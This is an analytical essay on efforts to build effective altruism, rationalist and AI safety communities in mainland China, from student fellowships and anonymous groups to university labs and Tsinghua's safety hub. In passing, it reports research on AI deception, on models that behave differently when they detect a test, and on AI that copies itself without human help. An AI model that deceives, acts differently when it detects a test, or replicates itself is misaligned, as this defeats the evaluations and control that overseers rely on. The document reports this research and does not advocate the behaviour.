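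They were more careful about the risks. They worried that members might adopt the movement's favourite causes without question, so the clubs would have students compare causes for themselves and would welcome people who disagreed. They also worried that a badly run club might damage effective altruism's reputation in China for years, and cited Todd's argument against hurried translation. They answered that other people were already spreading similar ideas, and that international schools were somewhat safer because they faced less government oversight and their students already read English. They planned to survey students, write a curriculum lasting several weeks and test it in one school first.

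The idea came from Charity Box, a Chinese charity evaluator that also runs a pledge to give 1 per cent of one's income, according to Thoughtworks' *Charity Box*. Charity Box had been considering something similar and was willing to help. The founder of the Arete Fellowship was less encouraging, calling it a particularly risky form of outreach in China.

Attracting students with a line on their university applications is probably a bigger problem than the paper acknowledges, because many will join only for that. The paper itself predicts that talk of changing careers or working on neglected problems would not appeal to many of them. Fundraising might suit these students better, but it is also the activity most likely to conflict with Chinese law. There is no public report of a pilot club.

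### Traces on other campuses

There is very little public evidence of other campus groups on the mainland. Judging by the titles in *China*, the forum has no other report from such a group. The best clue is that Siddiqui and Wei (2022), in *A review of the Schwarzman Scholars program for EAs*, invited readers to contact them about "EA-related activities at Schwarzman". Schwarzman Scholars is a one-year master's programme at Tsinghua University in Beijing, taught in English to about 150 students, a fifth of them from China.

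Effective altruism reached some of these students. One graduate listed it among the philosophies of life that he met through his classmates and that greatly influenced him. Siddiqui used part of the year to find out whether community building suited him. But the review does not describe the activities, and calling them a chapter would overstate the evidence. They also may not have involved many other students at Tsinghua, since the scholars live, eat and study mostly in their own college.

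Neither Peking University nor Duke Kunshan University, another Sino-foreign campus, has a readily visible chapter. This is poor evidence that none ever existed, because a group as discreet as the Arete Fellowship could operate at either without leaving much trace online. Activity elsewhere is still much more visible. Astral Codex Ten's *College EA Meetups Everywhere* advertised 79 university meetups in 15 countries in a single round, and organisers in Hong Kong could announce a one-day *EA Summit* for March 2026 under the movement's name.

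### The anonymous community

The anonymous organisation that raised money on Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, reports the largest audience of any of these attempts. It publishes articles, offers training to students and professionals, and hopes to build a community of effective donors. On their Manifund profile, *ChineseEA Communities*, the organisers say that a Chinese organisation does better at home without an explicit connection to foreign platforms. They told potential donors that they had attended several of the movement's conferences and had received money from well-known funders of community building.

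They asked for $70,000 and received $3,934, less than 6 per cent of the goal. Of this, $1,628 came through Manifund's *EA Community Choice*, the account for a 2024 scheme that topped up donations to community projects. The other nineteen donations ranged from $10 to $600. The project did fairly well by the standards of that scheme, which paid $107 to a group in Latvia, $311 to one in New Zealand and $458 to one in Abuja.

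Anonymity probably made the appeal harder. The careful wording reassured one donor and another trusted the team's local expertise, but a third reader asked how the project guarded against corruption. The organisers replied that they were quite transparent on their Chinese platforms but could not go into detail on Manifund. Donors could ask for more information privately, but otherwise they had to take the project on trust, and few people will give thousands of dollars that way.

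The only risk the organisers named publicly was a shortage of money. They closed the appeal about six months after the donations because no more were coming in. By then, according to figures no outsider has confirmed, they had published what they called a significant amount of Chinese content and held more than ten events, in person and online, with a typical attendance of 50. That attendance is about four times the size of the last Arete cohort, but coming to one event takes much less commitment than eight weeks of reading, and the same people may have come each time.

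The organisers had spent the Manifund money on salary, but said they would continue the project despite the failed appeal. Most of their funding already came from wealthy individuals in China, so they depended less on foreign donors than a student group with a grant from abroad would have. They also didn't have to replace a leader whenever one left for a semester in New York. If their account is accurate, it is the best support so far for the claim that residents can do what foreign students cannot.

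## The case for teaching AI safety without effective altruism or rationalism

The Arete Fellowship taught the ideas of effective altruism but left the movement out of its advertising. Lao Mein, a pseudonymous LessWrong writer in China, thinks the ideas themselves put people off, and that AI safety would spread faster there without them. The case comes from two posts, *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* of April 2023 and its sequel of 22 May, *AI Safety in China: Part 2*, and from the long arguments in their comments. Lao Mein began writing because some foreigners had taken newly proposed Chinese AI rules as a sign that Beijing would agree to a treaty. Most of the evidence on both sides is personal experience.

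### An idea people accept and then forget

In Lao Mein's experience, AI safety isn't a strange idea in China. Co-workers who heard about the risk did not deny it or play it down. They found it interesting, said they might change jobs if a company paid a lot for AI safety work, and went back to what they were doing.

Effective altruism gets a much worse reception. The sequel calls it a "toxic brand" and blames this on the idea of altruism itself. Lao Mein had heard Chinese people describe an American's wish to change the world as a childishly naive reason to go to college. They respect someone who works extra hours for an employer, but assume that anyone who volunteers at a local charity has time that isn't worth paying for. Donating looks just as foolish to people who lived on far less a few years ago. Rationalism is easier to accept, but Lao Mein considers it "just extra baggage" because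 an engineer can understand the danger without it.

Lao Mein also looked through the Chinese forums on effective altruism, rationalism and AI safety, and found that most members were expatriates or lived abroad and that most posts were in English and repeated or translated Western ideas. When a reader asked for links, Lao Mein named only the Tianxia Forum, and admitted that finding discussions among native speakers would probably take more digging. That forum's entry requirements would be expected to produce a membership of expatriates, so its membership is weak evidence of what people were discussing in Chinese elsewhere.

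Lao Mein guessed that only ten to twenty people in China had jobs in AI safety, most of them expatriates and effective altruists, and that fewer than ten worked on technical alignment. The only significant organisation was Concordia AI, which did field-building.

Lao Mein blamed the lack of progress mainly on a shortage of people who could deal with both Western effective altruists and Chinese engineers. The founder of CSAGI, a small alignment group, was paying for everything himself because he could not work out how to get Western non-profit funding. Chinese effective altruists weren't funding him either, and Lao Mein suspected that each side was waiting for the other to get in touch. The group said in the comments that a lack of money was slowing its research, and Lao Mein replied that the Chinese effective altruists had expressed interest in funding it.

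This is only one case, but it is better documented than anything else in the two posts. It also counts against a complete break with effective altruism, because the potential donors were effective altruists. An AI safety group that cut its ties with the movement would still need go-betweens and would have to find other funding.

### Paying researchers

Lao Mein proposes hiring researchers. The best way to give a field status, according to the sequel, is to "overpay researchers and have them tell their friends". The researchers would do exploratory work on something easy to explain, such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Lao Mein guesses that ten graduates doing technical work in Shanghai would do more to build the field than ten expatriates in Beijing hired to build it.

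Competent graduates with machine learning skills might cost $30,000 a year or a little more, while the best graduates of top universities started at over $100,000. Even at $30,000 each, ten researchers would cost $300,000 a year, more than four times what the anonymous organisation tried to raise on Manifund. Lao Mein also wanted employers to drop "purity tests", the preference for people who promise never to work on making AI more powerful, and wrote that Chinese researchers find these tests repugnant.

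High pay could attract people who mostly want the money. One commenter on the first post said that field-building elsewhere had already brought in people who made no progress on the central problem. Lao Mein later answered that the research itself was less urgent than building a community of respected researchers, who would influence elite opinion and eventually policy, since the government listens to experts. A mediocre team might therefore still be useful, although officials could just as easily conclude from its work that the subject was unimportant.

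A student society can't pay salaries, so Lao Mein's view of unpaid work, taken strictly, also counts against a volunteer AI safety club that never mentions effective altruism. Such a club would need to offer students a personal benefit, such as skills or a route to a job.

### Is altruism the obstacle?

One reader complained that the first post offered "~0 evidence" from sources such as Chinese newspapers, and asked for links. The complaint is fair. Lao Mein's observations may well be accurate for one circle of engineers, but the posts apply them to well over a billion people. After the sequel, Lao Mein planned a detailed post with citations on why altruism is a bad match for China.

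Another commenter, who had not lived in China since 2015, knew many young people there who cared about equality and altruism and were trying to do good. A Chinese magazine had recently interviewed this person about AI safety. The interview drew more than 100,000 views on WeChat and only positive comments, and a few readers got in touch out of interest in effective altruism or AI safety. The comments are weak evidence, because the operator of a WeChat account can choose which ones to display. The view count is stronger evidence, but it mostly supports Lao Mein's own claim that AI safety is not a strange subject in China. Only the few readers who got in touch about effective altruism are evidence against the claim that it repels people.

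A third commenter was surprised by the hostility to altruism, because Chinese schoolbooks and media are full of altruistic messages. Pupils learn to imitate Lei Feng, a soldier the Party promotes as a model of selfless service, and a well-known Confucian ideal is to worry about the world's troubles before anyone else does. Lao Mein replied that parents and teachers regularly take children aside to tell them this is all "LARP" (live-action role-play), meaning that people act it out without believing it.

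Other readers suggested that people mostly distrust those who claim to be altruistic. One wrote under the sequel that many families remember being cheated by smooth talkers who said they were working for everyone's benefit. The commenter thought most people would not mind someone who helped others without claiming moral authority. Fear may also play a part. Commenters on the first post discussed a 2006 case in Nanjing, in which a court made a man pay towards the medical costs of an injured woman he had taken to hospital. The court reasoned that nobody would help unless they felt guilty.

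How an organiser should respond depends on which explanation is right. If Chinese students distrust moral display, a group could drop the talk of saving the world and keep the practical question of which charities work. One commenter pointed out that effective altruists also tend to consider volunteering at a local charity naive. If students don't think they owe strangers anything, changing the presentation won't help much. The pledges at NYU Shanghai and the existence of Charity Box show that some people in China will give, but both groups attracted people who were already interested.

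alkjash (2026), in *On Social Reality in China*, supports some of Lao Mein's account. The essay describes a deep cynicism about human nature, in which people admire strength and competence more than kindness, and a society that enforces good behaviour mainly through shame. But alkjash left China at the age of four, relies on older relatives and Chinese popular culture, and labels the essay "intuitions and anecdotes". It adds another informed impression, with the warning that younger people have rejected part of this outlook.

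People who know China well can also disagree about which ideas sound strange. A Chinese commenter told Lao Mein that the plain argument for human survival worked, and that the problem was effective altruism's odder ideas, such as uploading minds to computers, extending life and minimising suffering. Lao Mein answered that mind uploading and life extension were far easier to sell than ending factory farming. An organiser who followed one person's advice about what to leave out might still put off people the other knows.

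### The quarrel over Harry Potter

The disagreement is clearest over *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's very long fan fiction in which Harry applies the scientific method to magic. Many people in the West discovered LessWrong through it. Lao Mein had seen someone propose a Chinese translation as an ambitious way to promote AI safety, and begged readers of the post to "please never ever do this".

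When they asked why, Lao Mein said the book was "insanely cringe in a Chinese context" and that this was impossible to explain to someone without the background. Several commenters replied that most Americans would find it embarrassing too, yet it had brought in many committed members. They asked why Chinese readers would vary less. One commenter, who shared Lao Mein's frustration with foreigners' ideas about China, thought the book would divide opinion in Chinese just as it does in English, which would make it a good way to find the right audience. But this commenter expected a translation to do almost nothing for alignment research.

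According to the most useful reply, the dispute depends on whether the people who enjoy the book are the ones AI safety needs, and whether everyone else would have dismissed AI safety anyway. In the West, the answer to both questions is roughly yes, because programmers and fan-fiction readers overlap, and the public already thinks of people who worry about computers as nerds. Lao Mein's account suggests that in China, many of the engineers worth reaching would avoid anything so odd. If Chinese people do not associate computing with fandom, a respectable expert could reach a wide audience that the book would drive away.

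Another commenter then pointed out that a Chinese translation already existed, with fairly good reviews and some discussion. This rules out the worst fears, since Lao Mein found people receptive to AI safety even with the book in circulation. But people who finish and review such a long novel mostly liked it. Nobody in the thread gave an example of an engineer whom the translation had recruited or put off.

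The choice also depends on how many students a campus group needs. A book that one student in fifty loves can attract enough people for a reading group but may not attract enough to found an official society.

### Translations and meetups

Beyond the novel, recorded Chinese-language rationalist activity is mostly translations, few of which have firm dates. The fan fiction was available by April 2023. On 1 October 2026, alkjash named three recent efforts to share rationalist philosophy and raise awareness of AI safety in China: Thoughts Memo, which has an account on the question-and-answer site Zhihu; a project called Babel Translation; and a LessWrong post titled *Please Give Them a Chance*. alkjash sees such work as preparation for an international pause in AI development, which is a much more political aim than most reading groups have.

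Some writing on AI risk reached Chinese readers by other routes. In March 2023, a Chinese academic newspaper published an article on existential risk by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and a co-author. The newspaper had approached the two after they wrote for *Time*. The co-author described the article in a comment on Lao Mein's first post.

Rationalist meetups and online groups are almost undocumented. The gatherings in Beijing and Shanghai that 80,000 Hours listed in 2018 were for effective altruists, and neither Lao Mein's two posts nor the comments on them mention a rationalist meetup in a mainland city. Such groups may still exist out of public view.

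### AI safety without the movements since 2023

Events since 2023 mostly support Lao Mein's claim that AI safety can spread without either movement. Soon after the sequel, several prominent Chinese figures signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. By 2026, Chinese business media were publishing long Western essays on AI safety. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* reports that one of these was *The Adolescence of Technology* by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Wall Street News, a large financial news provider, ran a nearly complete translation that left out a paragraph about the Chinese Communist Party. A reader who had blamed the language barrier for the lack of AI safety work in China now looks at least partly right.

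Chinese researchers also study the technical questions. Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* describes their papers as closely matching Western work on subjects such as self-replicating AI, deception and models that behave differently when they detect a test. The host calls a paper on the gap between a model's obedient answers and its internal representations a "total LessWrong cultural victory". The researchers could use ideas that LessWrong had helped to develop without joining its community.

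Others have come to similar worries by their own reasoning. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a viral post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the AI company DeepSeek, who expects AI to lead either to communism or to a world like that of the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, where a few companies control nearly everything. Liu feels compelled to join a "cruel arms race" because other companies would build the technology anyway. But he wants advanced AI to be cheap and open to everyone, and he does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. A course that presented those companies as the responsible ones would probably alienate him.

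In November 2026 the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. This is very close to what Yudkowsky has feared for decades. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Jacques Thibodeau's follow-up to his post *The Western AI safety playbook doesn't transfer to China*, notes that the article does not call for slowing down and may express only the journal's view. Thibodeau's impression is that Chinese companies now take human-level AI seriously but not yet superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

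This suggests that Lao Mein was right that people accept the subject easily, but their acceptance may be shallow. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) reports that many people in China find warnings of an AI catastrophe remote and distinctly Western. They might expect the authorities to cut off the power and the internet and arrest those responsible. Someone who believes this understands the problem well enough to propose a solution, but has not considered an AI that could prevent it. The essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* finds leading scientists' views broadly reasonable but sometimes fuzzy, as if the scientists had never faced the kind of debate common on LessWrong. This supports the commenters who told Lao Mein that alignment researchers need some of rationalism's habits, even if they never hear the word "rationalism".

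### What to teach instead

One of Lao Mein's critics was willing to drop effective altruism but wanted to keep part of rationalism. The commenter called Yudkowsky's essays "wildly inappropriate" for China but thought forecasting and the study of cognitive biases would probably fit well. That is plausible, because a student can practise forecasting and check the results without accepting any claim about what we owe to strangers. The commenter worried, however, that rationality might catch on while AI safety did not.

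Another reader suggested describing AI risk in the language that Party officials use among themselves, for example by saying that nobody knows how to build "an AI with Chinese characteristics". Lao Mein told foreigners not to try this. China came to treat climate change as its own serious problem, and Chan (2026) argues in *How China became climate-pilled* that AI safety likewise has to become a domestic priority for policymakers instead of a foreign demand. A campus group could follow the same principle by starting with Chinese researchers and Chinese models.

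The proposal that would suit students best came from a commenter on the sequel, who suggested offering coding lessons, using them to discuss AI, and advertising both subjects. The commenter got the idea from foreign religious groups in Albania that gave free English lessons, which the commenter assumed were mainly for recruitment. That association is unfortunate, because Lao Mein had already said that people who try to sell altruism sound like members of a doomsday cult. A machine learning course with a few weeks on alignment would be less likely to give that impression, provided it didn't end by inviting students to join a movement.

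## The case for courses and fellowships run by professional organisations and universities

People who hold the fourth view want professionals to teach students about AI risk because professionals need fewer approvals. A student who wants to teach classmates in a registered club needs an adviser, a supervising unit and approval for every meeting. A professor can add readings on AI risk to a course the department already offers, and an organisation outside the university can invite foreign speakers without asking a Youth League committee.

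They also think students would get more out of these programmes. Lao Mein's co-workers said they might move into AI safety if a company paid well for it, which an unpaid club cannot do. A professor can offer course credit, co-authorship of a published paper and a reference, and students now have some employers to show the reference to. In October 2026 Concordia AI's newsletter covered a new safety department at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. There is also a state-backed China AI Safety and Development Association, which Singer and colleagues describe as the work of some of the country's top AI thinkers.

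### Tianxia, Concordia and the lectures of 2022

Someone who asked online in 2022 which organisations worked on AI safety in China was told of two, Tianxia (天下) and Concordia Consulting (安远咨询), which later became Concordia AI. Tianxia's name appears on both the fellowship that Todd praised and a forum whose applicants are expected to have twenty hours' prior engagement, so the forum suited people who already knew the ideas. Concordia tried to reach people who worked on AI and might never have encountered those ideas.

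That year Concordia finished what one of its research analysts called the first lecture series on AI alignment in China. The speakers included Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback, and Brian Christian, whose book *The Alignment Problem* introduced many general readers to the subject. Rohin Shah, David Krueger, Jacob Steinhardt and Max Tegmark also spoke. The audience heard the arguments from some of the people who had made them, but all six worked in Britain or the United States, and none of these six was a Chinese researcher whom the audience could take as a role model.

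To advertise the lectures, Concordia translated some alignment texts from English. Todd had wanted translation to come last, but Concordia's translations were less risky than the ones he had in mind because they covered a technical subject and accompanied an event where readers could ask questions. They also avoided the problem of translating "effective altruism". The analyst's description is evidence that Concordia could hold such an event openly, but not that the event changed anyone's career, because it doesn't give the length of the series, the size of the audience or what listeners did afterwards.

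The person who had asked about Chinese organisations thought that courses should have priority over translations of general career advice. A reader who starts with an interest in doing good must come to like effective altruism, decide that alignment is important, and decide to work on it before asking where to begin. Many people would drop out at each step, and those who got to the end in Chinese would find few, if any, structured ways to learn the necessary skills. The questioner therefore wanted a translation of *AGI Safety Fundamentals*, the course that many student groups abroad used for their fellowships. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people.) Lao Mein reached much the same conclusion a year later, for the different reason that altruism puts Chinese engineers off.

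Chinese academics already had ways to meet and discuss AGI. The questioner had found the Chinese Association for AGI, which was about to hold its seventh annual conference, at a university in Lanzhou. It welcomed philosophers, psychologists and lawyers as well as computer scientists. Judging from a machine translation of its website, though, the association was more interested in building AGI than in making it safe.

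Safety still had some senior supporters. In 2021 Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, two scientists on a committee that advises the government on AI strategy, wrote an article with colleagues about the risks of AGI. They summarised possible approaches to alignment from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and said that China had paid the subject relatively little attention. Huang also endorsed the Chinese edition of *Human Compatible*. A lecturer who wanted to put AI risk on a reading list could now cite two government advisers, which is much safer than citing a forum in California.

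Concordia's analyst was less impressed by the research. Many Chinese safety researchers worked on robustness (keeping a system reliable when its inputs are unusual or hostile) or interpretability, but few worked on how to specify a system's goals, which the analyst considered closer to the central problem of alignment. A student looking for a supervisor in 2022 would have found it much easier to study how image classifiers fail than how an AI might develop the wrong goals.

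### What an organisation can do in public

Concordia has since become a good example of how much a recognised organisation can say. Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast Cognitive Revolution, described its work after spending two weeks in China in July 2026. Concordia runs a website that scores 47 advanced models for capability and for safety, covering risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Models that anyone can download, most of which are Chinese, tend to do worse on safety than the mostly American models that companies keep on their own servers. Concordia also reviewed ten large Chinese developers and found that only five had recently published a safety evaluation with a model, and that those five did not do so for every release.

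Concordia publishes the scores openly from Beijing, in Chinese and English, and Labenz saw no sign that this caused it difficulty. A registered student club would have to show a website like this to the Party's student-affairs department before publishing it, and an adviser on a one-year term might well doubt that criticising Alibaba was worth the trouble. However, the government wants expert help with model testing, so Concordia's freedom to publish test results is little evidence of whether it could campaign against a government policy, which it has not tried to do.

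The same standing attracts speakers. In July 2026 Concordia AI held a safety forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which President Xi Jinping opened with a speech. According to Concordia AI, the forum's participants included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, and Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory. They discussed open models and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable AI. The Arete Fellowship could not have attracted these people, but its fellows had to defend an opinion to the same small group every week for eight weeks, whereas students at a forum mostly listen for a day.

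Some events are more open to newcomers. MuShanghai's *AI Security Day* advertised an afternoon workshop on AI safety research and field-building at an Alibaba site in Shanghai, with an option to join online. The programme listed an overview of Chinese research by a member of the Open Community in AI Safety (China) and a talk about fellowships by someone from the Singapore AI Safety Hub. A campus organiser would want to offer something similar, with an introduction to the field, a chance to meet others and a next step. The workshop was part of a week of events for people who build AI products, and the invitation did not mention effective altruism.

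### Learning alignment in a research group

For most students, joining a professor's research group is the more practical way into the field. Yang Yaodong's group at Peking University is among the best known. Yang is executive director of the university's *Center for AI Safety and Governance*, which brings together computer science, law and ethics. Its stated mission includes preventing risks from the most advanced AI. The university's *LLM Safety Alignment Center*, on the site of an institute in Shanghai, also builds on his team's research. The team organises the subject under four aims for an AI system: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality (RICE).

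One of the team's methods, Safe RLHF, gives an idea of what a student in such a group would learn. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and training then pushes the first model towards answers with high predicted scores. But the qualities people want in an answer often conflict. The most helpful answer to a question about poisons may also be the most dangerous, and with a single score, the person comparing answers has to decide how much danger a given amount of help is worth.

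Safe RLHF separates the two judgements. People say which answer is more helpful and, independently, which is more harmful. One model learns to predict helpfulness, R, and another learns to predict harm, C. Training then looks for the behaviour with the highest average R among those whose average C stays below a limit d:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d.

The algorithm maximises E[R] − λ(E[C] − d) and keeps adjusting the weight λ. It raises λ when the answers are too harmful, so that harm counts for more, and lowers it when they are well within the limit, so that the model can be more helpful. The group also built BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers that people have labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness.

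A student can work on Safe RLHF for a master's degree, publish the result and take the skill to almost any company that trains language models. They don't have to believe that AI could cause human extinction or give away a tenth of their income. Lao Mein thought this kind of work would appeal to Chinese engineers. But the method relies on people being able to recognise harmful answers. Much of the worry that started the field concerns AI whose plans people could no longer judge, and a student could become very good at Safe RLHF without thinking much about that problem.

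Other universities have taken up the more distant problem, at least in name. Beijing Normal University's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established* describes a laboratory led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, with Peking University and Beijing Normal University as partners. "Superalignment" usually means aligning AI that is much more capable than people. The city of Beijing presented the laboratory at the Zhongguancun Forum, a large technology conference, as one of a group of institutions working on AI safety and governance. A Beijing Normal University student who wants to discuss superintelligence can therefore apply to a city-endorsed laboratory, while starting a club on the subject requires twenty signatures and a review by the Party committee.

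### Universities in place of non-profits

Labenz gives the fullest explanation of why so much depends on professors. In the United States, he says, anyone can set up a non-profit and pursue an odd idea for years if one rich person agrees to fund it. American AI safety began that way, long before most universities took it seriously. Chinese non-profits depend much more on government approval. Most provide services that everyone already agrees are useful, and their donors tend to be just as conventional. A small group with an unusual theory about AI has no obvious way to get approval or funding, so most Chinese safety research comes from universities, with some from companies.

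Labenz speaks no Chinese, found the live translation of panel discussions hard to follow and does not name the people he met, so nobody can check what they told him. But he paid for his own trip, apart from about half a dozen meals. His description of the country's institutions comes from conversations with people who work in them, and they would know if non-profits were doing most of the research. His account also fits the history of the earlier groups, since both CSAGI and the anonymous community on Manifund struggled to raise money abroad.

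Labenz thinks Chinese universities took up AI safety faster than American ones, though later than American non-profits. One advantage for students is that university teachers already hold permanent posts. NYU Shanghai lost its fellowship when one person left, but a professor may run a group for thirty years and has older doctoral students who can teach the new ones.

Relying on professors also limits who can enter the field. In Berkeley or London, someone who studied history or left university early can join an evening reading group and work up to a job at a non-profit. A Chinese student who needs a professor must first get into a university with a suitable one, usually in computer science and often through very competitive graduate admissions. The groups described here are at some of the country's most selective institutions, so they don't help a second-year philosophy student in Wuhan,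 whom a club might have welcomed.

### The safety hub at Tsinghua

In July 2026, a couple of days before the Shanghai conference, Tsinghua's College of AI launched an AI safety hub that was closer to the non-profits Labenz had in mind. The launch was a full day of speeches and research talks. Tsinghua reported it on 21 July under the headline 清智人工智能安全枢纽启动仪式暨人工智能安全国际学术研讨会顺利举行 (roughly, "Launch ceremony of the Qingzhi AI Safety Hub and international academic symposium on AI safety held smoothly"). Labenz, who was in the audience, could not find a report of it in English.

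The college was only two years old. Tsinghua University had founded it in April 2024 under Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. A year later, Yao told undergraduates that he wanted it to equal the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Stanford, and that it had started from nothing by borrowing professors from elsewhere in the university. A hub lets such a new college quickly bring in experienced safety researchers it doesn't yet employ.

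Several speakers at the launch said they wanted the Tsinghua hub to be like Constellation in Berkeley or the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA). Both are shared workplaces where researchers from different organisations work next to each other, meet visitors and often find their next job. Labenz recalls the speakers counting about sixteen such hubs worldwide. The Tsinghua hub plans to invite researchers from abroad for residencies in Beijing and to pay for its students to visit hubs in other countries. One of its five founding board members is a European professor who is moving to Tsinghua to help run it.

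The launch is the best single piece of evidence for the institutional approach, because the people involved were clearly not trying to go unnoticed. A student's proposal for an effective altruism group at NYU Shanghai ran into trouble over its connection with one organisation in Oxford, but at Tsinghua senior academics stood on a stage and named foreign organisations as their models. Researchers showed the logos of American and British safety groups on their slides, including METR and Apollo Research, which test advanced models for dangerous abilities and deception, and the British government's AI Security Institute. The five board members then put their palms on small podiums and graphics filled a large screen behind them, which Labenz found endearing.

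The two cases differ in subject as well as in the seniority of the people involved. Effective altruism is a foreign social movement with views on how people should spend their money. AI safety was a subject that President Xi had spoken about by 2026, calling in his Shanghai speech for safeguards against loss of control to improve faster as AI advances. A professor who proposed an effective altruism hub at Tsinghua might have had no more success than the student did.

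The source of the hub's funding is less clear. Labenz understood that it came from neither the government nor the university and supposed that it was philanthropic, but he said he did not entirely follow the explanation. If he is right, at least one donor in China was willing to support AI safety through a famous university. That would suggest that the earlier groups struggled to raise money as much because of who was asking as because of the cause.

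The hub is less than five months old, and Labenz heard only about plans for it in July. Whether it helps students beyond Tsinghua will depend on who may apply for a desk. Constellation and LISA are useful largely because people from many organisations pass through them. If the hub mostly serves students the college has already admitted, it will have good connections but fewer people from other organisations.

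### Counting papers

The most common evidence that this approach works is the number of research papers. Labenz cites a public database that Concordia released with *State of AI Safety in China* in July 2026, which shows that Chinese researchers produced a couple of papers a month on the safety of advanced AI in 2023 and 50 to 60 a month by the middle of 2026. For comparison, he used AI models to estimate how many such papers the English-speaking countries produce, and got guesses between 50 and a few hundred.

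The size of the increase depends heavily on the starting point. In its May 2024 report, Concordia AI had already counted nearly 15 papers a month. From that level, output grew about fourfold in two years, which is still fast but much less than the twenty-five-fold or more implied by "a couple". The count also depends on the criteria, since someone has to decide whether a paper on tricking a robot's vision is about the safety of advanced AI or ordinary engineering.

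The 2024 report gives more detail on what the researchers were studying. Alignment work had expanded beyond improving RLHF to questions such as how several AI systems behave together. Researchers were testing models for power-seeking and for help with chemical or biological weapons, whereas earlier tests had concentrated on rude, biased or politically unacceptable answers. Interpretability research on the largest models was still rare. By 2026 Labenz could name several Chinese papers on it, and he saw a talk on confining dangerous knowledge to parts of a model that a developer could switch off. He had been excited for months about almost the same idea from an American group. So the analyst's 2022 complaint that Chinese safety research avoided the central questions is now out of date.

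None of these figures counts people, and a community consists of people who know each other. Concordia identified 11 key research groups in 2024. If each had written one paper a month, they would have supplied most of the national total without any of their students ever meeting. A doctoral student may write one safety paper because the supervisor has a grant for it, then go back to making models faster the next year. The database would count that paper the same as one by somebody who plans a career in safety. It would also miss a reading group where nobody publishes but three members decide to apply for a doctorate. Better measures would be how many authors write a second safety paper after leaving the group where they wrote the first, and how many work with someone from another university.

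### What professors may leave out

The main objection to leaving the subject to universities is that academics will avoid questions that could harm their careers. Labenz asked a professor who had published a great deal on AI safety whether his colleagues read the scenario *AI 2027* or compared their p(doom), their estimates of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, over lunch. He said they didn't, and called the scenario "too political" because it deals with rivalry between China and the United States. The question about p(doom) seemed to surprise him, and he asked whether Americans really talked like that.

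Labenz attributes this partly to the kind of person who becomes a professor anywhere. Someone who has risen from a doctorate to a permanent post has learned to be original within limits and to avoid seeming strange, whereas the people who first raised the alarm about AI in America were often strange and did not mind. He warns visitors from that community that they may not find their counterparts in China.

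Chinese researchers' guiding principle may have a similar effect. Zhou Bowen proposed in 2024 that AI should develop along a "45-degree line", with safety and capability rising at the same rate. Labenz thinks many Chinese researchers accept this, and that it implies there is little point in preparing for abilities no system has yet. A student trained on that principle will learn to fix problems in this year's models and next year's. Effective altruists and rationalists usually argue the opposite, that some problems have to be solved before the dangerous system exists because there may be no second attempt.

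Another gap seems to come more from people's training than from fear. Throughout his trip, Labenz asked whether anyone was trying to base an AI's values on Confucian thought, and he found nobody who was. One professor told him that their generation probably knew less traditional philosophy than any other in Chinese history, because they were all engineers. The question is not politically dangerous, and a philosophy student in a reading group might have raised it early on.

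But the objection goes too far if it means that professors avoid the alarming possibilities. In a 2024 paper, a Chinese team found that AI systems could already copy themselves without human help. Yao and others signed a 2026 statement warning of losing control over increasingly autonomous AI, as Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* reports. The statement came from the fifth of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series that Yao, Bengio, Russell and Zhang Yaqin started in 2023. Yao has a Turing Award and runs a college. A lecturer on a short contract may feel less free to follow him, but can still assign the statement to a class and point out that the dean signed it.

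This evidence suggests that professors avoid a narrower set of topics, namely national rivalry and open speculation that would make them look unserious. These topics matter, because anyone who wants to know whether countries could agree to slow down has to discuss the rivalry. But a registered club would not be much freer to discuss them, since it answers to the same university. Only friends who read together in private escape that supervision, and they give up the rooms, credentials and jobs that make institutional programmes attractive.

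Defenders of the universities can also point to scale, since fifty to sixty papers a month is 600 to 720 a year. If every paper had one student author who was new to the subject, the universities would introduce fifty to sixty times as many people to AI safety each year as the last Arete cohort did. The true number could be higher or lower, because most papers have several authors and many authors write more than one. Most of these students would learn one technical problem well but might never hear the wider argument for working on it. The twelve at NYU Shanghai heard that argument for eight weeks, and one of them was strongly considering a career in AI safety afterwards.

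## Why the groups stayed small

Nine of the twelve participants in the last cohort of the Arete Fellowship at NYU Shanghai completed the course. That rate, 75 per cent, is about the same as elsewhere. Javier, a former president of the effective altruism group at the University of the Philippines Diliman, reports that 28 of the 36 fellows on its first course in 2021 graduated, or 78 per cent. AI Safety Collab, which helps local groups run an eight-week course, reports a completion rate of 63 per cent. Organisers supplied all three figures and may define completion differently. Even so, poor teaching is unlikely to have kept the groups small. It is harder to explain why so few groups started and why the known ones didn't last.

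The Diliman group did much better at finding successors, since five of its fellows joined its executive board. It had also accepted students from several universities, which a registered society in mainland China is not allowed to do.

### Restriction on campus

If official restriction were the main cause, universities should have turned groups away and off-campus organisers should have done better. The little evidence available fits both predictions. The student committee at NYU Shanghai worried about one group's ties to Oxford. The anonymous community on Manifund, which needs no university's approval, reports much larger gatherings than the fellowship's. No other effective altruism or AI safety group is known to have applied for registration at a mainland university, so nobody can say how often such applications would fail.

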